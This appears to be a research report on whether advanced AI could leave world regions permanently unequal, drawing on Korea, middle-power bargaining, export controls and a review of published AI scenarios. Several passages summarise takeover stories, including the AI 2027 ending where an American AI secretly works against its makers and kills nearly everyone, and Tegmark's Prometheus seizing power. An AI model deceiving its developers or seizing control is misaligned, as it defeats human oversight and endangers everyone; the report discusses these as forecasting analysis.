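Korea is the longest modern test of whether politics alone can keep neighbouring economies from converging. When the United States and the Soviet Union divided it in 1945, the two halves had the same language and culture and had shared a government for centuries. The North had most of the heavy industry and electric power. Average incomes in the North and South were probably similar until around 1970.

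The Bank of Korea estimates that income per person in North Korea is about a thirtieth of that in South Korea, and South Koreans live about ten years longer. South Korea was about that poor in the early 1960s, so the North is about 60 years behind. If the two were equally rich around 1970, the lag has grown by about a year every year, and the gap will be permanent if that continues. These figures are rough because North Korea publishes little data and the Bank of Korea values the North's output at South Korean prices.

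Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, so distance does not explain the gap. North Koreans were also able to work with modern firms. From 2004, South Korean companies ran factories at Kaesong, just inside the North, and eventually employed more than 50,000 North Koreans there. The South closed the complex in 2016 after the North tested a nuclear weapon and launched a long-range rocket.

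North Korea has let in some modern technology. It has several million mobile phones, but most users can reach only a domestic network of approved material. It has also developed nuclear weapons and trained some of the world's most successful hackers. A closed government can stay fairly close to the frontier in the technologies that protect it while its people fall decades behind. Such a government might run excellent AI systems for its army and police and deny them to everyone else.

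Korea's example seriously weakens the argument that rulers will accept AI once the gains are large enough. Catching up with the South would make North Koreans about thirty times richer, and the North's leaders have had half a century to observe the South's example. They have presumably concluded that they would lose power if they opened up. A superintelligence could offer larger gains without changing that conclusion.

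But few governments have held out for so long. China began opening its economy in 1978 and Vietnam in 1986, and both then grew quickly. East Germany lasted about 40 years, and West Germany then paid heavily to rebuild it, so its recovery was a rescue rather than ordinary catching up. North Korea has also had unusual help from China, which trades with it and does not want it to collapse. North Korea's case shows that political separation can last for generations, but the country has only about 0.3% of the world's population, and most regions are unlikely to follow its example.

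### How middle powers might keep their access

Countries such as Britain, Japan and Germany want AI but do not control the leading companies. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects such middle powers to bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits unless they act soon. Leicht explained how they might avoid this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded while Fable was offline.

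Leicht mainly advises countries to hold something that the United States needs. An AI can design a drug or a robot, but somebody still has to test the drug and build the robot. European countries, Japan and South Korea already make machinery and components that are hard to replace. Leicht wants them to fit factories with sensors that send results to the AI, and to train workers to change the production process quickly. Leicht also wants them to screen foreign buyers, because owners may otherwise sell their factories for a few billion dollars before they understand how much AI will make the factories worth.

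Countries could also offer computing power in return for access. American AI companies are short of data centres, which take about 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could supply a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years might ask for a written promise of the same models the American market gets. Leicht would rather countries made such deals with companies than with the US government, which has tied technology agreements to unrelated demands. Talks under a British-American technology deal, for instance, ran into a dispute over food safety standards. A company with valuable data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against a ban.

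The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that companies could do nothing if Washington was determined to cut a country off, as SK Telecom had discovered. Leicht replied that the deals are meant for a different danger, in which a model is available throughout the American market but not to foreigners. He argued that if the government trusts every American business with a model, it cannot be very worried about security, and allies should find it easy to get an exception. For restricted models such as Mythos, allies would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on ties to China.

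This reply is persuasive for commercial disputes, but the June order is a precedent against it. The order was written to exclude only foreigners, and the government let Americans back into Mythos first. Leicht also admits that no existing deal guarantees equal access, so nobody knows whether such a promise would hold.

Reed also questioned whether dependence would be so bad, since Europeans could buy ever better products from American firms. Leicht agreed that they might be well off in absolute terms, but saw a danger that the United States could cut them off with little harm to itself and then demand almost anything, such as land, a military base or a natural resource.

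The alternative is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, which a coalition of Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford. The project would need around three million advanced Nvidia chips, about half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. It would also need American coding agents, at least at first. The United States could withhold both the chips and the agents, impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence.

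The coalition could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment and memory in return, but its members would have to stay united, and those with good relations with Washington would be tempted to drop out. Leicht thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost and does not expect the project to happen.

Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar view of frontier models, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. They recommend combining access guarantees, domestic data centres, open-weight models and shared regional projects. A country with its own data centres and a downloaded model would at least still have a working AI during a ban.

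All of this helps countries that have money, power stations or specialised industry. Mali, for example, has no chipmaking equipment to withhold and little spare electricity to offer. The poorest countries would depend on joining a regional group, selling minerals, or finding suppliers who wanted their business for political reasons.

### What makes exclusion last

The most durable AI restriction so far is on ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines, which the Dutch government has never let the company sell to China. No other company makes them. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, so China could not simply buy from another ally of the United States. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce comparable machines until after 2030. ASML loses some revenue but has plenty of customers elsewhere.

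Restrictions have been much weaker where any of these conditions was missing. Models comparable to Fable for the disputed task were already available from several companies and from China. The American government wanted Nvidia's sales to China enough to reverse its ban on the H20 within months. Allies would not accept the three-tier rule. In Kahn's article, the security researcher Peter Girnus recalls that American limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s also largely failed. Software is easy to copy, and programmers abroad could write their own.

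Allies can be easier to exclude than rivals when they lack substitutes. Leicht points out that one argument for selling chips to China is that China will otherwise build its own. Europe would go without, so Washington would risk less by refusing to supply it.

Superintelligence could make exclusion easier to sustain. An intelligence explosion might leave one company so far ahead that its customers would have no comparable supplier. Followers would also find it harder to build a substitute if the leader would not let them use its AI to do so. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits Fable's help with frontier AI research. A leader that could make almost everything at home would also lose less by giving up foreign sales.

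That last condition would probably take the longest to meet, so countries with factories, minerals or chipmaking machines could still bargain for access at first. An early promise of access would later be worth little unless the follower had built its own AI and industry in the meantime.

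## How published scenarios treat regions, and why most give the world one outcome

Forecasters often write about superintelligence in scenarios, which are detailed stories of one way the future could go. Most of these stories give the whole world one outcome, such as extinction, plenty for everyone or rule by a single power. This agreement is some evidence against a lasting gap between regions, but only if the writers considered each region and concluded that all would end up alike. To help judge whether they did, readers can check which places appear in a scenario, whether they end up differently, and what connects them.

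In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds superintelligence while a Chinese rival trails by about two months. In one ending OpenBrain races ahead, and in the other it slows down to make its AI safe. The AI Futures Project's sequel, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

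Other texts are less like stories. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, gives eight scenarios of world politics after AGI. CFG's *The future of AI*, written in Brussels, gives five scenarios. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes what powerful AI could achieve if all goes well. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) lists 12 possible aftermaths of superintelligence, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* offered prizes for hopeful accounts of 2045.

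| Text | Places that appear | Differences at the end | What connects the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | United States and China, others briefly | None, because nearly everyone dies | One AI that runs both leading countries |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | No poverty anywhere, but the United States is in charge | Foreign aid and a world government |
| AI Futures Project | United States, China and "observers" | Two countries decide and the others share the benefits | A treaty on chips and AI |
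| Pavel and colleagues | United States, its rivals and others | Some countries gain power and others trail | Rivalry, or a joint halt |
| CFG | Europe and the United States, among others | Europe gains ground in one scenario | Competition and open models |
| Amodei | Rich and developing countries | Poor countries catch up only with deliberate effort | Aid, policy and the spread of technology |
| Conn, on Tegmark | Mostly humans and AIs, not countries | Zones differ in a few of the 12 | A ruling AI, or property rights |
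| Future of Life Institute | US, EU, China, India, Africa, South America | All are doing well | A balance of power |

### Shared endings with a gap inside them

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI secretly works against its makers. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AIs direct the building of robot factories without the usual permits. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month. On its own, the zones' industry would double in about a year, but trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster. Zones open around the world only in late 2029, when the first ones have probably at least doubled in size. Regions are therefore diverging when the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

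The slowdown ending is more useful for studying regions, because people survive it. In February 2028, people in the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily, aware of "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". A year later, basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Around 2030, countries join a world government that the United States controls under the United Nations' name.

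By this report's definitions, this gap is not transient, because it narrows through aid rather than through the ordinary working of the economy. Much of the gap also remains despite the aid. Everyone in the story has enough, but people who had invested in AI become much richer than the rest, and most of those investors presumably live in rich countries.

The gap in control over resources may become permanent. The American and Chinese superintelligences bargain over space. The American one gets the property rights to most of it and plans to settle the universe with "Americans and their allies". The Chinese AI, which cares nothing for the Chinese people, takes the rest. No African or South American AI takes part. The happy ending contains the kind of irreversible claim to resources that Forethought describes, and the outcome looks the same everywhere only because the story presents it in terms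 of poverty.

*AI 2040* gives other countries a somewhat larger role. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and parts of this sequel, explains its plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down about 98.5% of existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, then raise the permitted level of AI together. Everyone in the world can use the resulting systems.

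Other countries join as observers with almost no voting power. In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the new wealth. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI.

The plan does address unequal growth between the two leaders. Alexander points out that if the United States grew at 150% a year and China at 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise ninefold in ten years. The treaty therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. By the same arithmetic, if another country grew at 50% a year while the leaders grew at 100%, their economies would grow about 18-fold relative to its own in a decade.

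The plan spreads power mainly among countries that already have some. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a deal "between all major world powers", which do not include the poorest countries. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan as spreading AI's power widely. That is true compared with *AI 2027*, which ends either in extinction or with a tiny group in control.

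### Texts in which places end up differently

RAND's scenarios are the clearest exception. Geopolitic.ro (2025) reproduces RAND's summary of three of them. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised, and the United States gains while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI.

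The first two scenarios end with some countries ahead of others, so they do show divergence. But they compare countries by power, and a country can lose power while its people become healthier and richer. They describe who would dominate world politics but not how people in Peru or Nigeria would live.

In CFG's "Plateau", a shortage of training data holds AI back, and American investment stalls. European companies build on free models, and by 2027 the most advanced work has shifted to small, cheap systems that run locally and suit particular languages and communities. Europe catches up because the leader stops advancing, as the growth models predict when technology reaches a ceiling. AI kept improving rapidly through 2026, so the scenario's dates were wrong, but a later plateau could have the same effect.

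Amodei opens the economic part of his essay, which *翻译* reprints with a Chinese translation, by asking whether everyone will have access to the new technologies. He distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating the disease. He is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can cure diseases, because an economy depends more on what people allow. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

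Amodei's essay describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow at 20% a year. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Ten years at 20% would raise the African figure to about $12,400, close to China's today. If American growth rose to 10% over the same period, American income would reach about $195,000, and the ratio of American to African income would fall from about 37 to 16. Even in Amodei's best case, a wide gap would remain after a decade, although life in Africa would be far better.

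*The AI Development Fallacy* (2024) objects that Amodei's essay ignores the political and institutional barriers that kept earlier technologies from enriching most of the global South. This is a little unfair, because Amodei calls rapid catch-up a dream and says it would take deliberate effort. But he explains in much more detail how AI would cure diseases than how it would get a reluctant government to reform.

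A Korean forecast from November 2026 comes closest to predicting a lasting split. Lee (2026), in *AGI 시대는 유토피아인가 디스토피아인가* (roughly, "Is the age of AGI a utopia or a dystopia?"), compares two hopeful scenarios with two bleak ones and concludes that two worlds will most likely exist side by side. In Lee's view, the outcome depends on how a society shares the gains. AGI brings plenty if there is a public fund like Norway's, but otherwise becomes a resource curse, in which a large source of income makes rulers less dependent on their people. Since countries choose their own institutions, the split could be between countries, but it could equally be between owners and workers in the same city.

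Writers concerned with poorer countries also tend to start from differences between regions. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect the technology to come mainly from the global North and its harms to fall disproportionately on southern countries with weak institutions. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, lists the relative decline of nations that adopt AI too slowly among the risks governments should prepare for. Both treat divergence as a danger, but neither describes what eventually happens to particular regions.

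A shared outcome can come from the instructions scenario writers are given, as in the Future of Life Institute's contest. Entrants had to assume that the United States, the EU and China had kept a steady balance of power, that India, Africa and South America were quickly becoming major players, and that the future looked bright. Because the rules assumed convergence, the entries are not evidence for it.

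The winning scenarios still varied. The Future of Life Institute's podcast describes *Core Central*, in which one central AGI system operates in a messy world of many powers. In *Hall of Mirrors*, another winner, inequality persists and AI divides people into media bubbles, leaving them unable to agree on what is true. *Digital Nations*, by a team based in Kenya, is about low-income countries coping with climate change and is one of the few such scenarios from Africa.

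### Whether one ruler means one outcome

Some writers give reasons for expecting a single outcome. The most influential reason is that a single power would end up in charge. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the major features of its territory. It could be a world government or an AI.

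Tegmark's book opens with a story of this kind. Math Scholar's *The future of artificial intelligence* recounts how an AI called Prometheus invents medicines, robots and tools of political persuasion, and effectively takes over the world within a few years. *Life 3.0 by Max Tegmark*, a reader's summary, says a takeover would be swift, so it would probably leave only one superintelligence dominant. A decisive strategic advantage, the extreme form of a lead in the growth models, would have the same result.

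But a world under one ruler can still have different outcomes in different places. LessWrong's *Singleton* points out that a singleton need not manage everything itself and could allow many forms of organisation within its domain. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", for example, divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including one for religious people and one for pleasure seekers, and lets people move between them. In Tegmark's "libertarian utopia", some zones belong to machines, some to humans and some to both. The differences in both scenarios last mostly because people choose them.

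Past rulers have also kept territories unequal against the wishes of the people in them. In 1900, the government in London ruled both Britain and India, and income per person was about seven times as high in Britain. A world government under American control might favour Americans. A singleton could give all regions a shared outcome by equalising incomes, but it could also make a gap permanent, because nobody could force it to change its policy. A writer who predicts a singleton therefore has to explain what it wants.

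Forecasts of extinction avoid this difficulty because if an AI kills everyone, no region does better than another. Such a forecast depends on the argument that an AI would do so. Lee cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose estimates of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Even at 16%, people would probably survive, and the question about regions would remain open.

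### Whether speed leaves no time for a gap

A fast takeoff might also seem to leave regions little time to diverge, though the scenarios imply this more often than they state it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, poverty disappears during 2029 and a world government forms around 2030, so any divergence lasts about two years.

Speed alone has the opposite effect, because very fast growth can turn even a short lag into a wide gap. Two years in *AI 2027* bring more economic change than most countries have seen in a century. In its slowdown ending, regions converge again through aid and American control, so the shared outcome depends on a political assumption.

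Alexander gives a different reason for leaving most countries out, which is that they cannot do much with AI. *AI 2027* similarly assumes that American companies have about 70% of the world's AI chips and China has about 10%. This is a good reason to leave other countries out of the contest for superintelligence, but it does not support assuming that they will share in the result, because countries with nothing to bargain with are the easiest to exclude.

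Alexander may also underrate these countries. Alexander writes that the chip companies and factories that matter are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". But allied governments protested against Washington's three-tier rule for chips until it collapsed, and ASML is a Dutch company. A treaty between two powers would probably need the consent of several other countries, which could ask for more than observer status.

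### How the form of a scenario hides regions

The remaining explanations concern method. Writers rarely give them, so they have to be inferred from how the texts work.

Many foresight teams begin by choosing two uncertain features of the future and drawing them as axes. CFG uses the speed of AI progress and the concentration of the most advanced systems. Each scenario is a point on the chart, and each axis describes the world as a whole, so teams can use the method without considering how Brazil or Indonesia is doing. They can still include regional outcomes, as "The Plateau" does for Europe.

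Scenarios written as stories also need a small number of actors. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and they place its competitors three to nine months behind. Most of the action involves one American company, one Chinese company and their governments. The passage on world reactions covers the Middle East, Africa and South America, where more than two billion people live, in a single sentence.

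Games may strengthen this habit. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the parts of governments and companies. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games about economic disruption from AI. A game can include only a limited number of players, so its designers have to omit most countries or combine them. This could leave out developments that matter. A story with two main countries, for example, has no place for an alliance of southern countries to pool computing power. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey in which more than 65% of respondents said that such an alliance, or a major open release of a frontier model, would spread frontier AI more widely by 2035.

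Where authors live also seems to affect how they treat regions. The American scenarios are mostly about the United States and China, CFG's Brussels team wrote a scenario in which Europe gains ground, and the Kenyan team wrote about low-income countries. Amodei, an American, is a counterexample, and a handful of texts is weak evidence. CFG also says it chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so Europe's success in one of them is not a forecast.

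Even when a scenario is based on an economic model, averages can hide gaps between regions. According to a footnote in *AI 2040*, quoted in a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output and the average person's real wealth both grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. In the scenario, average wealth keeps pace with output because the population barely changes and everyone receives a "citizen's dividend".

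An average of this kind is compatible with very different distributions of income between regions. Suppose rich countries start with 60% of world income. If their incomes rise 320-fold and everyone else's rise 20-fold, the world average still rises 200-fold, but the ratio between the two groups becomes 16 times as large as before. The dividend might prevent the gap from widening this way if it were the same in every country, but we can't tell from the average whether it would be.

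Finally, many scenarios exist to influence one decision. *AI 2027* branches at a committee vote on whether to slow down, and *AI 2040* recommends a deal to two governments. A writer who wants the reader to compare two choices has good reason to leave out whatever would be the same under both. This would explain why regional detail is sparse, although Kokotajlo and colleagues say their aim is predictive accuracy.

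### How climate researchers model regions

Other fields study the distant future while keeping countries separate. Development economists usually begin with regions. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, for example, compares electricity, skills and institutions around the world, and starts from the observation that earlier technological revolutions left much of the developing world behind. But this work is about current AI and the next few years. Economists who model regions carefully mostly leave out superintelligence, and most people who write about it don't discuss regions.

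Climate research is a closer comparison because it looks ahead to 2100 and also relies on stories. Researchers need income projections for each country, since rich countries tend to emit more and poor ones cope less well with floods and heat. They use five storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which economists and demographers have turned into projections for most countries. The figures below are approximate, in 2005 dollars adjusted for local prices. On the same basis, world income per person was about $10,000 in 2010.

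| Pathway | Growth in income per person | Inequality | World income per person in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | High in poor and middle-income countries, medium in rich ones | Falls between and within countries | $80,000 |
| Middle of the Road | Medium and uneven | Falls moderately | $60,000 |
| Regional Rivalry | Slow | High, especially between countries | $22,000 |
| Inequality | Low in poor countries, medium elsewhere | High, especially within countries | $38,000 |
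| Fossil-fuelled Development | High | Falls strongly, especially between countries | $140,000 |

In "Regional Rivalry", nationalism revives, governments concentrate on their own security and food supply, and both trade and investment in education decline. In "Inequality", a well-educated, internationally connected part of the world runs the advanced industries, while poorer societies do labour-intensive work with simple technology. This resembles the world UNDP fears AI will create, although researchers wrote the storyline years before ChatGPT.

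The best-known income projections come from economists at the OECD, led by Rob Dellink. In their model, the most productive countries advance at one rate, and every other country closes part of the gap each year. Both rates depend on the storyline. In "Inequality", for instance, low-income countries catch up slowly and the rest at a medium pace.

Small differences in this speed have large effects by 2100. Take a country that starts in 2010 with a tenth of the frontier's income. If it closes 3% of the proportional gap every year, it reaches about 86% of the frontier level by 2100. If it closes 1% a year, it reaches only about 39%. (These speeds are illustrations, not the OECD's own values.)

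The climate pathways also show that using two axes does not force scenarios to leave out regions. One axis is how hard it would be to cut emissions, and the other is how hard it would be to adapt to climate change. The designers then added numbers for each country because other researchers needed them, while AI scenarios have had no users who needed such numbers.

The pathways' growth models assume that poor countries will eventually catch up and differ mainly in how quickly this happens, so they hardly allow for a country that stagnates indefinitely. The political scientists Halvard Buhaug and Jonas Vestby have criticised the pathways as too optimistic about poor countries at risk of conflict. None of the pathways includes growth of 30% a year.

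Scenario writers could still use the method with little extra work, since readers would learn a lot from just a lag for each region. The 200-fold growth in *AI 2040* is about 53% a year, compounded continuously. If a region followed the same path three years behind, the leader would be about five times as rich throughout the decade. If sharing AI under the treaty cut the lag to six months, the leader would be only about 30% richer. Everyone may well benefit from the plan, as *AI 2040* claims, but the length of the lag would make a large difference to how people live.

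### Fortress World and Separate Silos

Some earlier scenarios also end in a divided world. In the 1990s the Global Scenario Group, a team of environmental researchers, described a "Fortress World", in which powerful groups respond to social and environmental breakdown by retreating into protected enclaves. They control the resources they need and keep the impoverished majority out by force. The gap persists because those inside the enclaves maintain it, much as North Korea's rulers maintain a gap from the poorer side.

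The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) includes a scenario called "Separate Silos", in which the world has split by 2040 into economic and security blocs around the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and a few regional powers. Each bloc tries to be self-sufficient, information stays inside separate national networks, and trade shrinks. Vulnerable developing countries are caught between the blocs, and some are close to collapse.

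Both scenarios are compatible with superintelligence, though neither requires it. AI could make a fortress cheaper to guard and a bloc easier to run without imports. "Separate Silos" also somewhat resembles events since 2022, with export controls on one side and refusals of foreign chips on the other. These older scenarios are no more reliable as forecasts than *AI 2027*, but they show that a coherent story about the whole world can give different regions different outcomes.

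### When a shared outcome is a fair conclusion

Extinction justifies giving every region the same outcome, if the case for extinction is sound. A halt to AGI, as in "The Corked Bottle", doesn't justify this, because it would leave today's gaps between regions unchanged.

An end to extreme poverty everywhere is also a reasonable forecast for a world that becomes extremely rich, because it would be cheap. High-income countries now produce roughly $65 trillion a year. If AI multiplied that by ten, 1% of it would be about $6.5 trillion, or $1,600 a year for each person in the poorer half of the world. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Donor governments now give only about a third of 1% of national income, so at that rate output would have to grow about thirtyfold to provide the same sum. The growth that *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* describe could fund it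 either way, provided the money reaches people whose governments may not want them to have it.

The same reasoning does not show that incomes or power would become equal. Rich countries that transferred 1% of their gains would keep the other 99%, and a country that lives on transfers would have even less bargaining power than one that sells copper or clothes. Scenarios that end with plenty for all are well supported if "plenty" means that nobody is poor. Those that imply regions have become alike usually don't explain how, and the two that do, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, rely on leaders who keep choosing to share.
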